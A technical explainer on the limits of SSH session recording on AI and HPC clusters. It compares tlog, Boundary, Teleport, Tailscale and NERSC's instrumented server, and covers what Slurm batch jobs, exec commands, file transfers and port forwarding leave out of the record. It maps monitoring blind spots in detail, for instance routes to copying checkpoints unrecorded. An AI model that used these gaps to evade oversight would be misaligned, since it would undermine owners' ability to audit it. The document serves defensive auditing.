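# What session recording misses on AI and HPC clusters: batch jobs, file transfers and SSH port forwarding

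## What a session recorder sees and where it listens

Session recording saves what passes through a user's terminal during a login so that a reviewer can later replay it at its original speed and see the commands and their results appear on the screen. Most recording tools attach to the pseudo-terminal (PTY), the software terminal that the operating system gives an interactive login. This works well on a server where people work by typing, but much of the work on a computing cluster happens without anyone typing.

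A cluster is a group of networked machines that many people share. The large clusters that train AI models are organized like those built for scientific high-performance computing (HPC). An engineer first connects to a login node, where users edit code, prepare data and submit jobs. A scheduler such as Slurm queues the jobs and starts each one on compute nodes, the machines with the GPUs, once enough of them are free. That may be minutes or days later, and the engineer need not be connected at the time. Login nodes and compute nodes usually mount the same shared storage, which holds datasets, source code and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, often with the training state, so anyone who copies one gets most of what the training run produced.

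Owners record sessions to reconstruct afterwards who did what. Red Hat's guide *Recording sessions* lists two uses, auditing users on security-sensitive systems and forensic review after a breach. HashiCorp's *Building resiliency into Boundary session recording* adds accountability, for example when a disgruntled employee denies having run a destructive command. It also notes that a company with no record of an intruder's movements may have to report the worst case to the public. HashiCorp sells a recorder, but its argument applies to any owner. On an AI cluster, owners often urgently need to know who read or copied a checkpoint, and whether a recording shows this depends on how the checkpoint was copied.

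### One connection, many channels

Users normally reach a login node through Secure Shell (SSH), an encrypted protocol for remote access. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Connection Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) defines how terminal sessions and forwarded connections travel as channels inside a single encrypted connection, once the two machines have set up encryption and the user has authenticated. A channel is a separate stream of data that each side identifies by a number. Either side may ask to open one by sending the channel's type and the amount of data it is ready to receive. The other side confirms, or refuses with a reason code. Several channels can be open at once, with their messages interleaved in the same connection.

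An ordinary interactive login goes like this:

1. The client opens a channel of type "session". In the standard, a session means the remote execution of a program, with or without a terminal.
2. The client sends a "pty-req" request on that channel, asking for a pseudo-terminal. The request gives the terminal's type, its width and height, and a list of modes, one of which controls whether typed characters echo back to the screen.
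3. The client sends a "shell" request, and the server starts the user's default shell.
4. Keystrokes then flow to the server and output flows back, both as channel data, until one side closes the channel.

Step 2 is optional, and step 3 has two alternatives. An "exec" request gives the server one command to run instead of opening a shell. A "subsystem" request names a service that the server has defined in advance. Ylonen and Lonvick expected these services to include file transfer, and SFTP is now the usual one. Only one shell, "exec" or "subsystem" request can succeed on a given channel, so a user who wants a shell and an SFTP transfer over the same connection needs two channels.

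The usual SSH client asks for a pseudo-terminal when it opens a shell, but by default it doesn't when the user puts a command after the host's name, as in `ssh host date`. An exec request can also carry something that a person wouldn't think of as a command. A client log that Justin quoted in a 2020 mailing-list reply shows an older-style file copy reaching the server as the command `scp -v -t /tmp`.

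Port forwarding carries another network connection inside the SSH connection and involves no shell. It has two forms. In one, the client's software accepts a connection on the user's own machine and opens a "direct-tcpip" channel, naming the host and port to which the server should connect. In the other, the client asks the server to accept connections on a given address and port. This "tcpip-forward" request applies to the whole SSH connection and belongs to no channel. Each time a connection arrives at that port, the server opens a "forwarded-tcpip" channel back to the client. Ylonen and Lonvick state that these channels are independent of any session, and closing the shell does not imply closing them.

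The opening messages alone are useful to an auditor. An exec request contains the command, a subsystem request contains the service's name, and a direct-tcpip request contains the destination and the address and port the connection came from. Software that handles the SSH messages could log all of this, but a recorder attached to the pseudo-terminal (PTY) stores none of it because these messages don't pass through the PTY.

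### Echo, output and keystrokes

Most recorders store only output by default, yet the playback shows what the user typed because of echo. Each typed character travels to the server, where the terminal or the shell sends it back as output to appear on the user's screen.

Tailscale, which sells private networking and has its own SSH server, publishes a small sample recording of a user typing `echo hi`. The file is a list of timed text fragments, each marked "o" for output. An "e" comes at 1.50 seconds, a backspace and "ec" at 1.58, then the remaining characters one at a time, and finally the "hi" that the command printed. Tailscale suggests searching such files as plain text, but in this sample the unbroken string `echo hi` occurs only in an invisible instruction that the user's shell sends to set the window title. If the shell set no title, a plain search for the command would find nothing,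 even though anyone watching the playback could read it. Converting the recording to screen text before searching is safer.

Recording keystrokes also captures text that never appears on the screen, especially passwords. Red Hat therefore leaves terminal input recording off by default and warns that turning it on stores every entered password in plaintext. Some owners still want keystrokes recorded, at least for the most powerful accounts. *Session Audit*, from SIMP, an open-source project for hardening Linux systems, describes a setup in which one tool records terminal sessions and a separate module, pam_tty_audit, records the keystrokes of root, the account with full control of the machine. To protect credentials, neither tool records while echo is off, as it normally is at a password prompt.

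### A wrapper around the user's shell

SIMP's setup records terminal sessions with tlog, an open-source program that Red Hat also ships. It replaces the login shell, the program that starts when a user logs in. According to ManKier's *tlog-rec-session*, the manual page for the recording component, it then starts the user's actual shell under a new pseudo-terminal, connects that to the real terminal, and logs what passes between them. Administrators can set this up for chosen users and groups without editing each account. Red Hat's *Configuring session recording by using the CLI* does this with SSSD, a service that manages authentication and access to user directories.

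tlog receives keystrokes, program output and changes of window size. By default, according to ManKier's *tlog-rec-session.conf*, it logs the output and window sizes but not the keystrokes. It collects data until ten seconds have passed or it has about two kilobytes, then writes the data as a JSON message to the system journal, the machine's ordinary log. It also prints a notice telling users that it is recording them.

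Most similar packages write files in their own format or upload to a custom server. According to *Tlog*, the project's description of itself, tlog is designed to send recordings to a log so that staff can store them centrally and search them beside other logs. The messages include the host, the user, an identifier for the recording, and the audit session ID, a number that Linux attaches to a login and to the processes that descend from it. tlog makes one recording per audit session, so if it starts inside a session that it is already recording, it only launches the shell. As a side effect, it does not record terminal windows inside a GNOME desktop, because they all share one ID.

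When tlog is the login shell, it can also handle exec requests, because SSH servers normally pass the command to the user's shell. Smith's *tlog causing SSH to not reliably run commands* (April 2022) describes a bug that shows this. With recording on, a loop of `ssh localhost date` kept hanging until someone pressed Enter, and with recording off it ran without hanging. Red Hat released a fix that November. However, tlog has to be on the machine that runs the command. In Red Hat's example, to record a remote `rm -f /some/file`, the administrator must configure tlog on the host that holds the file. Even there, a successful `rm -f` prints nothing, so a recording of output would contain very little. A forwarded port starts no shell, so tlog does not handle it.

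Root can disable or bypass the recorder, and a journal in its default configuration is held in memory and lost at reboot. Red Hat lists these limitations, yet it describes the recording as an "unchangeable record of all commands, output, and error messages". An owner who wants to use the recordings as evidence should send them to another machine as they are written.

### A proxy in the connection's path

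A recorder can instead run on a proxy, a separate machine through which every connection must pass. SSH encrypts traffic between client and server, so a proxy that only relays the traffic can record only ciphertext. To record anything readable, the proxy has to act as the server for the user's SSH connection, decrypt the traffic, and open a second connection to the destination.

HashiCorp's Boundary, a product that controls access to servers, works in this position. All connections go through a machine called a worker. According to HashiCorp's *Session recording*, the worker writes the recording to its local disk and moves it to external storage when the session ends. HashiCorp's *BSR file data structure* describes a folder for each SSH channel, with separate files for the data and the requests sent in each direction, so the recording includes typed input as well as output. A summary file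 gives the channel's type, its start and end times, the number of bytes sent each way, the subsystem or exec program if there was one, and the direction of any file transfer. Every folder also has signed checksums that an auditor can use to detect later changes.

Boundary's web player shows much less than the recording files contain. HashiCorp's *Read a BSR file* explains that the player uses only the outbound messages. HashiCorp provides no tool for reading the other data files, though it publishes the format so that others can write one. The player handles interactive shells, and for an exec request it displays the command beside its output. It cannot play back file transfers or port forwarding, although the stored recording contains all the bytes. An auditor who relies on the player could wrongly conclude that Boundary had not recorded a file transfer. HashiCorp estimates that a recording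 takes about 20 KB of storage for a minute of simple shell activity and about 50.1 MB for sending 50 MB of data.

Teleport, a competing access product, can also record at its proxy. In this mode the proxy presents the client with a host certificate that Teleport generates, then makes its own connection to the destination. But for an SSH session it stores the PTY output, which Teleport describes as a document of "what a user saw". Boundary and Teleport can therefore occupy the same place in the network and keep very different records, because the position only limits what a product could store.

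Teleport considers its proxy mode the less secure option because an attacker with physical access to the proxy could find decrypted traffic and client keys in its memory. Teleport switches to this mode automatically for destinations that run OpenSSH, the standard SSH server on Linux. A typical login node runs OpenSSH, so many clusters will use proxy mode despite the risk.

### The SSH server itself

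The SSH server on the login node already decrypts the connection and creates the pseudo-terminal (PTY), so it can record the session without intercepting anything. Teleport records this way by default on machines that run its own SSH server, saving the PTY output as a compressed sequence of timed events. Administrators can choose how strictly to guard against gaps in the recording. In synchronous mode, the server sends each event to a central service as it occurs and ends the session if it cannot record an event. In asynchronous mode, the server keeps the recording on its own disk until the session ends, then uploads it. This lets work continue through a network failure, but increases the risk that someone will tamper with the file or delete it before the upload.

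Tailscale also records in its own SSH server, and streams the output to a separate recorder machine. It records whatever a program sends as output, but not keystrokes. With older versions of `scp`, that output includes the binary data of the transfer, which is useless to watch and possibly sensitive. If the recorder machine is unreachable, Tailscale by default lets the session go ahead unrecorded, but an administrator can change a setting to refuse the login instead. Tailscale doesn't record sessions with an ordinary OpenSSH server, even if they cross a Tailscale network.

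Both companies chose to store the terminal's output, although an SSH server also receives every channel request and could log those too. NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, recorded more by using its own instrumented SSH server.

Moving the recorder does not help it capture what happens beyond the terminal. Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF* acknowledges that a standard recording of a script contains the script's output but not the commands inside it, which is one reason Teleport also offers kernel-assisted recording. Even with kernel-assisted recording, the session may not include commands run through background services such as the scheduler, which starts most of the work on a cluster.

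### What a standard terminal recording holds

The table assumes a recorder that covers the login node and keeps terminal output but no keystrokes. It names products where they differ.

| Activity | How it reaches the cluster | What the recording holds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed command | Shell request with a pseudo-terminal | The command as echoed, and its output | Input that does not echo, such as passwords |
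| Script | A command typed in the shell | The line that started the script, and whatever it printed | The commands inside the script |
| Exec command | Exec request, usually without a pseudo-terminal | With tlog, the output; with Boundary, the command and its output; with a recorder of PTY output only, nothing unless the client requested a pseudo-terminal | The command itself, in recorders that keep only output |
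| Scheduler job | A submission command typed in the shell | The submission command and the scheduler's reply | Everything the job does later on the compute nodes |
| File copy | Exec request (older `scp`) or subsystem request (SFTP) | Usually nothing readable; Tailscale keeps the raw bytes of older `scp` transfers, and Boundary stores the data without playback | A readable account of which files moved and what they contained |
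| Forwarded port | A direct-tcpip channel, or a tcpip-forward request | Nothing; Boundary stores the data without playback | The destination, the duration and the content of the connection |

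## Commands and scripts that run without a terminal

An engineer who runs `ssh login01 ls /checkpoints` on a laptop sends an exec request and gets a directory listing back without opening a terminal on the login node. People occasionally do this by hand, but automation does it constantly. The tlog bug that Smith reported, for example, consistently stopped Ansible, a tool for configuring many machines over SSH, while it gathered facts about the host.

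A script leaves a gap in the recording even when the user has a terminal and the recorder works properly. Suppose an engineer types `./nightly.sh`, and the script compresses a directory of checkpoints, copies the result to another filesystem and prints "done". The recording will contain the script's name and the word "done", but not the commands that compressed and copied the checkpoints. If the engineer wrote the script in a recorded editor session, that recording may include its text, but the file could have changed before it ran. A determined user can get around terminal recording, and ordinary automation leaves the same gap unintentionally.

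### What tlog, Teleport and Boundary keep

For an exec command, tlog keeps the output but apparently not the command. When tlog is the login shell, it receives the command with the option `-c` and, according to ManKier, passes both on to the real shell. *Client hangs if user has tlog session logging enabled* (Ossman, 2024) includes the log message from when ThinLinc, a remote-desktop product, ran a program on a server over SSH. The message is the first in the recording and contains the host, the user, the time and two lines of output. The terminal type field is empty, and there is no field for the command. An auditor would have to work out from the output which program had run.

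Ossman was investigating a different problem, a ThinLinc client that kept waiting for those two lines. The client reads them from standard error, but tlog had merged that stream into standard output. Because the streams are merged, an auditor also can't separate a program's error messages from its results.

What tlog records also depends on how the administrator installs it. By default, SIMP starts tlog from a hook in the login shell, which covers interactive sessions on privileged accounts but cannot be relied on to record exec commands. Administrators can instead make tlog the default shell, so that it records all sessions.

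Teleport does the reverse of tlog and keeps the command without its output. Its session recording has nothing to store without a pseudo-terminal, but Teleport also keeps an audit log of individual events. According to Teleport's *Audit Events and Records*, a remote command produces an "exec" event with the command, its exit code and any error. For `ls /checkpoints`, an auditor would learn that the command ran and succeeded, but not which files it listed.

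Supervision of interactive sessions may also fail to cover exec commands. Some Teleport users are allowed to work only while a moderator watches. In August 2026, Teleport disclosed an already fixed flaw that let such a user run exec commands unsupervised by using an approval for a file transfer.

Boundary stores both the command and the output, but playback in older versions leaves out the command, according to HashiCorp's *Recorded sessions operations*. An owner with an older version can look for it among the stored channel requests. Even the current player silently omits some requests and settings that can change what a program does. HashiCorp lists this as a security concern, and it is a good reason to base a serious investigation on the stored files.

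In their standard form, none of the three products records the commands inside a script. But if the user uploaded the script through Boundary, its text is somewhere in the data stored for that transfer.

### The instrumented server at NERSC

NERSC, the main open-science computing centre of the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, modified its SSH server to deal with exec commands and announced the new server in September 2008 (NERSC, 2008). The centre's biggest security problem was stolen accounts. Several thousand researchers had shell access, and only the commands distinguished an intruder with a valid password from a legitimate user. Security staff could once read login sessions from network traffic, but SSH had encrypted them.

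*Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation* (Campbell, 2011) describes the version then in use. NERSC added logging calls to OpenSSH at points where the server chose between paths or reached a final state, such as running a command. Each call wrote an event as a line of structured text. The server sent these events over an encrypted link to another machine, where Bro, an intrusion-detection system, checked them against the centre's rules. Because the SSH server didn't judge whether an event was suspicious, staff could add a rule without changing the server and could test it on old logs.

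The list of events covers far more than a terminal recording does:

| Group | What the NERSC server logged |
|---|---|
| Authentication | The user, method, result and addresses; attempts with an invalid user name; the fingerprint of a public key; passwords, if the site chose to build the server that way |
| Session | Each request on a channel; the text of an exec command and whether it ran with a terminal; requests to forward connections; the exit status |
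| Channel | Opening and closing; data in each direction, with separate events for channels without a terminal; notices that the server had skipped data or stopped sampling |
| Server | Starts, restarts and exits; regular heartbeats; the beginning and end of each connection |
| SFTP | Activity in the file-transfer subsystem |

Nearly every event also included a timestamp and identifiers for the server and the client's session, so the analysis machine could reassemble the events of each login. The server logged port forwarding requests but not the forwarded data.

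*Instrumented SSH* (Campbell and Lant, 2009) reports that the first version of NERSC's server missed what attackers did in shells they started with an exec request. These shells gave them an interactive session without a terminal. Attackers used this method more often than NERSC had expected, and the developers then added proper handling of channels without a terminal.

A channel without a terminal may carry a few typed commands or an enormous binary file, and copying all of it to the analysis machine would have slowed down large transfers. By default, the server therefore copied the first 1,024 bytes, then checked what share of the data was non-printing characters. If the share was above 30%, the server treated the data as binary, stopped sampling and logged that it had done so. Otherwise it continued, up to a limit of 0.5 MB. If an exec command streamed out a checkpoint on an AI cluster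 with these settings, the record would contain the command's text and roughly the first kilobyte of data. Investigators would have enough to start from, but could not establish from the record which weights left the machine.

The server also cut off long output on ordinary terminals, keeping at most 15 lines or 64 KB after each user input. For `ls -l`, it kept the echoed command and the next 14 lines. Campbell argues that the output of a large compile, for example, has almost no security value, and that most sensitive events come near the start of an interactive session. This makes sense for catching intruders, but a long listing of a checkpoint directory would be incomplete in NERSC's log, while a tlog or Teleport recording of the same terminal would normally contain all of it.

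NERSC put users' work ahead of a complete log. If the analysis machine or the link to it failed, the SSH server discarded events and kept running. Campbell and Lant also describe an option to keep passwords out of the log by discarding whatever a user types straight after a prompt reading "Password:" or "Passphrase:". It catches most passwords but misses those typed at other prompts, which some programs use.

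#### Results and overhead

By 2011 the server had run in production on about 350 hosts for nearly three years, with around 4,000 user accounts and an average of 52,000 logins a day. It had helped staff find roughly three dozen stolen accounts since 2009, or more than one a month.

In one case, a NERSC user had the same password at another site, which attackers had compromised. The intruder started a shell with an SSH exec request, downloaded and compiled an exploit, ran it without success, deleted the files and disconnected. The log contained each command and the exploit's own messages. The session had no pseudo-terminal, so a recorder attached to one would have stored none of this. In another case, two intruders shared a terminal and typed messages to each other, leaving several thousand lines about their methods. They logged in to 19 systems but never gained root access.

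Campbell calls these results closer to anecdote than to a test, because NERSC had no control group. Nobody knows how many intruders the server missed, or how many of the three dozen the staff would have found anyway. Campbell and Lant say that many of the signs Bro looked for appeared in no other log, which suggests that the server helped the staff find intruders.

The modified server added little overhead. Campbell ran a set of 13 remote commands, including `ls`, `configure` and `make`, on the original and modified servers. The average time rose from 42.78 to 43.03 seconds, or about 0.6%. Copying files of around 100 MB with `scp` showed no measurable difference: a binary file took 9.85 seconds on both servers, and a text file took 0.70 seconds on the original and 0.69 on the modified one. However, the modified server stops sampling early in a large transfer, so these figures measure the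 overhead of NERSC's limited log, not of storing every byte.

NERSC still appears to use this approach. In an undated notice to users, NERSC says it runs a modified SSH on all its systems and analyses the sessions with Zeek, formerly Bro. It records most keystrokes and anything its systems display on the user's screen. NERSC warns that this may include passwords, and that it also records sessions users open from its systems to other institutions. The notice does not include the current sampling limits, so the figures from 2011 may be out of date.

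### Recording what programs do

NERSC's server could log the line that started a script, but not what the script then did. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory found this limit when they tested the server against auditd, the part of Linux's auditing system that writes the logs. auditd can record system calls, which are the requests programs make to the kernel, for example to open a file or start another program.

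*iSSH v. Auditd* (2012) compared NERSC's tool, iSSH, with auditd. It found that iSSH was good at logging keystrokes and raising alerts, but could not tell whether anyone had edited, moved or copied files within the system. If a user typed a copy command, the log would contain the text but no independent evidence that the copy took place. If a script made the copy, the log might contain no trace of it. auditd could track file access and was much more thorough, but it also logged harmless activity, produced many false alarms, and could fill the directories that held its logs.

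This was a contribution to a student showcase, so it's best treated as a practical trial of two tools, not a benchmark. `scp` transfers were faster with the NERSC server, which looks odd next to Campbell's result. This is probably because NERSC had also added patches from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, unrelated to logging, that speed up large transfers. The main finding about files is more reliable because it follows from where the tool captures data.

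#### Teleport's enhanced recording

Teleport set out to solve the same problem with less data and a clearer link to the user. *BPF to transform SSH Sessions to Structured Event* (Jones, 2020) explains that the company first considered extracting commands from the terminal's text, but could not do it accurately enough to avoid false alerts. It rejected Linux's auditing system because of its effect on performance. It chose BPF, which lets small programs run at chosen points inside the kernel and report what happens there. Jones cites a comparison under heavy load in which a BPF tool for tracing opened files used 1% of the CPU, while an older Linux interface used 67%. The 1% figure is for one underlying tool, and Teleport's whole feature could use a different amount of CPU.

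Teleport runs three BPF programs that report each program that starts, each file a program opens, and each TCP connection a program makes. Even a simple command can start several other programs. In a sample that Jones reproduces, `man ls`, which displays a manual page, starts eight.

These reports cover the whole machine, so Teleport needs a way to pick out the ones that belong to a particular login. It uses control groups, a Linux feature for managing sets of processes together:

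1. When a session starts, Teleport launches a new copy of itself and places it in a control group with a unique ID.
2. The user's shell starts inside that group, and so do the programs that the shell launches, including those inside a script.
3. Each BPF report includes the ID of the group that the program belongs to.
4. Teleport looks up the ID and adds the session and the user's name to the event.

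This design dates from 2020, and some of it may have changed. Teleport's guide for version 18.7 has settings for where the control groups are kept. The guide for version 18.10 omits them, but its sample events, some from 2023, still contain a control-group ID.

The feature is off by default on every machine. Once an administrator turns it on, Teleport records two of the three event types unless the user's role specifies otherwise:

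| Event | What it records | Default once the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| `session.command` | A program that ran, with its path, arguments, parent process and return code | On |
| `session.network` | A network connection, with the program, the destination address and the port | On |
| `session.disk` | A file that a program opened | Off |

In the guide's example, a user runs `curl` to fetch a web page. The command event records the program and the web address. A network event a hundredth of a second later records the server's IP address and port 443. Both events contain the same process ID and session ID, so an auditor can be confident that this command made that connection.

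For the imagined `nightly.sh`, the command events would list the compression and copy programs with their arguments, which would probably name the checkpoint directory. This is much more informative than the word "done". But much of the work on an AI cluster happens in Python, and a Python program can read and copy a file without starting another program, so it would appear as a single command event. An owner who wants to know who opened a checkpoint should turn on disk events, though there will be many more of them. Teleport seems to be designed for this volume, since its default buffer for disk events is 16 times the size of each of the other two. A disk event shows only that a program opened the file. It doesn't include the data or show where the data went.

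#### Where the kernel events stop

The BPF programs run on the same machine as the user's commands, and the guide requires that machine to run Teleport's own SSH service on Linux kernel 5.8 or later. A login node that runs OpenSSH behind Teleport's proxy will therefore not produce these events.

Events can also go missing on a busy machine. According to Jones, the BPF programs drop events if other software can't take them fast enough, which protects the machine's performance but leaves gaps in the log. Events could also be lost between the machine and Teleport's central service, because version 18 kept audit events in memory and dropped some when delivery fell behind. Version 19, released in November 2026, stores them on disk by default until it has delivered them, but encrypts them only if the owner has turned on encryption for session recordings. Without encryption, an upgrade could leave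 sensitive details from commands readable on the login node's disk.

Teleport warns that anyone with root access can interfere with the recording, and that the events may lack details such as a program's environment variables. Jones argues that the ordinary terminal recording is more robust, since its data must pass through Teleport, while the kernel events depend on the host to report them accurately. The difference is clearest when Teleport records at a separate proxy. If it records on the login node, an intruder with root access there can interfere with both kinds of recording.

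The guide lists systemd, crond and atd among the background services, or daemons, whose commands may fall outside the recorded session. Systemd manages services on most Linux machines, while crond and atd run commands at set times. When a user uses one of them to start a program, the daemon becomes the program's parent, so the program may not join the control group of the user's login. Slurm also starts its jobs through daemons, usually on a different machine from the one where the user logged in.

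## Slurm batch jobs

Suppose an engineer runs `sbatch eval.sh` on the login node at 4 p.m. to evaluate a checkpoint on eight GPUs. Slurm prints `Submitted batch job 48213`, and the engineer logs out. The job starts at 2 a.m. the next day. A recording of the login session contains the command and its output, but ends about ten hours before the job starts.

### From sbatch to the job's processes

Three background programs do most of Slurm's work. The controller, slurmctld, accepts jobs and decides when and where they run. The node daemon, slurmd, runs on every compute node and starts the jobs there. The database daemon, slurmdbd, stores accounting records. The engineer's job goes through them like this:

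1. `sbatch` reads the script on the login node, including any lines that begin with `#SBATCH`, which set options such as the number of GPUs. It sends the script, the options and the user's environment variables to slurmctld.
2. slurmctld assigns a job ID and saves its own copy of the script. According to Slurm's manual page for the command, `sbatch` exits at this point, although the job may wait in the queue for some time.
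3. When enough nodes are free, slurmctld sends the script to slurmd on the first of them.
4. slurmd starts a helper process, slurmstepd, which runs the script under the user's account. Anything the script prints goes to a file, by default `slurm-48213.out`, and not to a terminal.
5. If the script contains an `srun` command, that command starts a job step. On each node that takes part, slurmd starts another slurmstepd, which runs the step's processes.
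6. slurmctld sends the details of the job to slurmdbd when the job starts and again when it ends.

slurmd normally starts when the machine boots, perhaps weeks before the job. The job's processes descend from slurmd and not from the engineer's login, and they have no pseudo-terminal. Installing tlog or Teleport's SSH server on the compute nodes wouldn't record them either, because both start recording when someone logs in, and a batch job involves no login there. Teleport's kernel events would miss them too, because Slurm puts each job in its own control group, outside that of any login.

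### Other ways to start work

Some Slurm jobs stay attached to the user's terminal, and a recording of the login contains much more of them:

| How the user starts the work | Where it runs | What a recording of the login contains |
|---|---|---|
| `sbatch` | Compute nodes, later | The command and the job ID |
| `srun` typed in the login shell | Compute nodes, while `srun` waits on the login node | The command, and whatever the processes print |
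| `salloc` with an interactive step | A shell on the first compute node of the allocation | The commands as echoed, and their output |
| `scrontab` | Compute nodes, at set times | The editing of the schedule, but none of the runs |
| REST API | Compute nodes, later | Usually nothing |

`salloc` reserves nodes and gives the user a shell. On clusters that use Slurm's interactive step, that shell runs on a compute node, and Slurm relays its text through the user's terminal on the login node. A terminal recorder on the login node therefore stores the session, but Teleport's kernel events from that node would include `salloc` and not the programs the user then starts on the compute node.

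`scrontab` is Slurm's version of cron, so one edit in a recorded session can lead to a job every night for a year. Jobs can also submit other jobs. The `sbatch` command then runs on a compute node, and no login recording contains it.

The REST API lets web portals and other software submit jobs over HTTP through the slurmrestd service. Users authenticate with a token and don't need an SSH connection. By default, they can create tokens with `scontrol token`. Administrators can turn this off or limit how long a token lasts, according to Slurm's configuration manual.

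Slurm can also reserve nodes for work that other software launches. *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026) describes "external jobs", for which Slurm only allocates the nodes and Kubernetes starts the processes. These jobs have no batch script or stored environment, so most of the records below would be empty.

### What Slurm can record about a job

Slurm keeps no accounting records until an administrator chooses where to store them. Large shared clusters usually do so, because they need the figures for billing and for dividing up machine time. The other records in this table also need an administrator to turn them on:

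| Record | What it holds for job 48213 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Job accounting | The user, job name, nodes, times, exit status, submission command and paths of the output files | The script's text and the machine the job came from |
| `job_script` | The text of `eval.sh` | The contents of any file that `eval.sh` calls |
| `job_env` | The environment variables at submission, including the name of the submitting machine | Changes that the script makes to them later |
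| `cli_filter/syslog` | The options and environment variables of the `sbatch` command | The script's text, and any job that arrives through the REST API |
| `AuditRPCs` | The address, user and type of each request to a Slurm daemon | The content of the request |
| Network and Lustre counters | The amount of data that moved while the job ran | File names and destinations |

Since version 21.08, Slurm has recorded the submission command in its ordinary accounting data, with no extra setting. It also records the command for job steps, so an auditor can often read the `srun` lines from inside a job even if nobody kept the script. Administrators can turn off recording of steps or output paths, so an auditor should check both settings before drawing conclusions from an empty field.

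By default, Slurm tracks processors, memory and energy, among other resources, but not GPUs. An administrator has to add `gres/gpu` to the list before the accounting database records how many GPUs each job had. This is easy to justify on an AI cluster because the GPU count distinguishes a large training run from a small job on the same nodes.

*Find out submit host of past job* (Grunewald, 2024) points out that Slurm may not keep a record of which machine a finished job came from. slurmctld has this information while the job is waiting or running, but the accounting database keeps it only if it also stores the job's environment. Grunewald decided against storing environments because of their size. Other administrators on the mailing list suggested having the prolog or epilog, the scripts that Slurm runs before and after a job, log only the few useful variables.

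slurmctld holds accounting records in a queue when the database is down and SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* warns that it drops records if the queue fills. SchedMD is the company that develops Slurm. Since version 25.11, Slurm can also send job details to Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, when a job starts as well as when it ends. That gives an owner a second copy outside the accounting database while the job is still running.

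#### Logs of the submission request

The `cli_filter/syslog` plugin runs inside `sbatch`, `srun` and `salloc` and writes the command's options and the environment variables to the system log as JSON. Unlike a terminal recording, it also covers an `sbatch` command run from a script or an SSH exec request. Slurm can run several such plugins in sequence, and each can change the options. An administrator should therefore put the syslog plugin last in the list, because otherwise, according to Slurm's manual, it may log different values from those that slurmctld received.

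`AuditRPCs` is a debugging flag that makes a Slurm daemon log every request it receives, before acting on it. Each entry gives the request's source address, authenticated user and type. For job 48213, slurmctld would log that the engineer's account sent a batch submission from the login node's address. This also fills the gap that Grunewald found. Most of Slurm's debugging flags produce messages only if the daemon's log level is "verbose" or higher, so it's worth checking that entries appear.

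When a job arrives through the REST API, slurmctld will probably log the address of the machine running slurmrestd. To find the user's own machine, an auditor would need the logs of slurmrestd or of a web proxy in front of it. In April, AWS (2026) added scheduler audit logs to its managed Slurm service, along with an option to export the logs of slurmrestd and slurmdbd.

Environment variables often contain secrets, such as AI engineers' access tokens for model repositories and experiment-tracking services. Both `cli_filter/syslog` and `job_env` would copy these secrets into a log or database. Since version 26.05, `sbatch` removes Slurm's own login token from the job's environment, but other programs' credentials remain. Anyone who stores environments should restrict access to them as strictly as to recorded keystrokes.

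### Stored scripts and environments

In *Store Job Scripts in Slurm Database*, Edmon (2019) asked SchedMD to archive job scripts because users tended to report a failed job days later, without the script. slurmctld had a copy, but on Edmon's busy cluster it discarded finished jobs after 15 minutes. Some sites had been copying the scripts out of slurmctld's working directory. SchedMD added the feature in Slurm 21.08, with separate flags for scripts (`job_script`) and environments (`job_env`).

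An auditor can read a stored script by running `sacct --batch-script -j 48213`. Only the job's owner and Slurm's operators and administrators may read it. The command requires a job ID because SchedMD wanted to stop users from overloading the database by requesting every script at once. This makes it awkward to find which jobs' scripts mention a certain checkpoint directory. The auditor has to start from a list of likely jobs or get a database administrator to search the stored text directly.

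Slurm may have stored a job's script even if a query for it returns nothing. In *enabling job script archival*, DelVento (2023) turned on archival and found that only root could read the stored scripts. Ordinary users couldn't read even their own, because the accounting database had no entries for those users. Adding the entries helped, but the problem returned after a change to Slurm's configuration. Administrators could still read every script, so an auditor should use an administrator account.

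#### How Slurm avoids storing duplicates

Slurm 21.08 stored a full copy of the script in each job's record. Since version 22.05, Slurm has kept scripts in a separate table and identified each by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole text. Slurm adds a script to the table only if no script there has the same hash, and the job's record points to the stored copy. A user who submits the same file a thousand times therefore adds only one copy.

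Edmon replied to DelVento with figures from a cluster that had archived scripts for years. Scripts took up 8.4 GB of a compressed database that held six months of jobs and occupied 29 GB on disk. Without compression, the whole database would have been about 90 GB. Edmon called the scripts "super useful" and their overhead small.

Hashing environments, however, saved little space on Edmon's cluster. Some variables changed depending on where the user was working, so few environments were identical. The table grew until the staff had to delete it, but they had rarely used it for debugging anyway.

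Senator (2023), in *CI/CD load (300K jobs in under a day) + job env. bug*, reports that automated testing at Los Alamos National Laboratory produced more than 300,000 jobs in under a day. The jobs submitted one another, and each added more text to an environment variable that lists software directories, so every job had a new, slightly longer environment. Slurm's database grew from about 10 GB to 82 GB. Environments took up 72 GB of that, or roughly 240 KB per job. Hardly any of the jobs can have come from a person at a terminal, so a terminal recorder would have missed nearly all of them.

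Juergen Salk told Grunewald that another cluster, with about 10,000 jobs a day, had run normally while storing both scripts and environments, although major Slurm upgrades took noticeably longer because of the larger database. For most owners, storing scripts and logging a few chosen variables seems better, because it takes much less space and copies fewer credentials.

#### The size limit

slurmctld rejects batch scripts above a set size, and Salk (2022), in *Size limit when using AccountingStoreFlags=job_script*, learned from SchedMD that the archive uses the same limit. The default was 4 MB in 2015 and still 4 MB on DelVento's cluster in 2023. A SchedMD developer gave it as 4 GB in the discussion of Edmon's request, but this looks like a slip. The current accounting guide still refers to the same setting, `max_script_size`, and administrators can raise it. They should then check the database's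 own limit on the size of a message, which SchedMD says must be larger than the script limit.

Very few scripts come near 4 MB, and `sbatch` refuses those that exceed it, so the archive should not contain truncated scripts. The usual workaround is to move the logic into a separate file and keep the job script short. SchedMD recommended this to a customer who tried to submit a 7 MB script (*sbatch submission failures for very large bash scripts*, 2015), and Andrus gave another administrator similar advice (*max_script_size*, 2021). Keeping the script short protects slurmctld from overload, but the archive then lacks the logic.

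#### Deleting old scripts

Old advice about pruning stored scripts is now misleading. In 2022, Slurm deleted nothing from its script and environment tables, and Edmon warned that they would grow forever even without duplicates. From version 23.02, Slurm deleted scripts together with the records of the jobs that used them, but this didn't help sites that keep job records permanently. Nielsen (2025), in *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table*, wanted to keep about a week of scripts at the Technical University of Denmark while keeping accounting records from the cluster's first day onward. Slurm couldn't do this, so Nielsen expected to leave script storage off.

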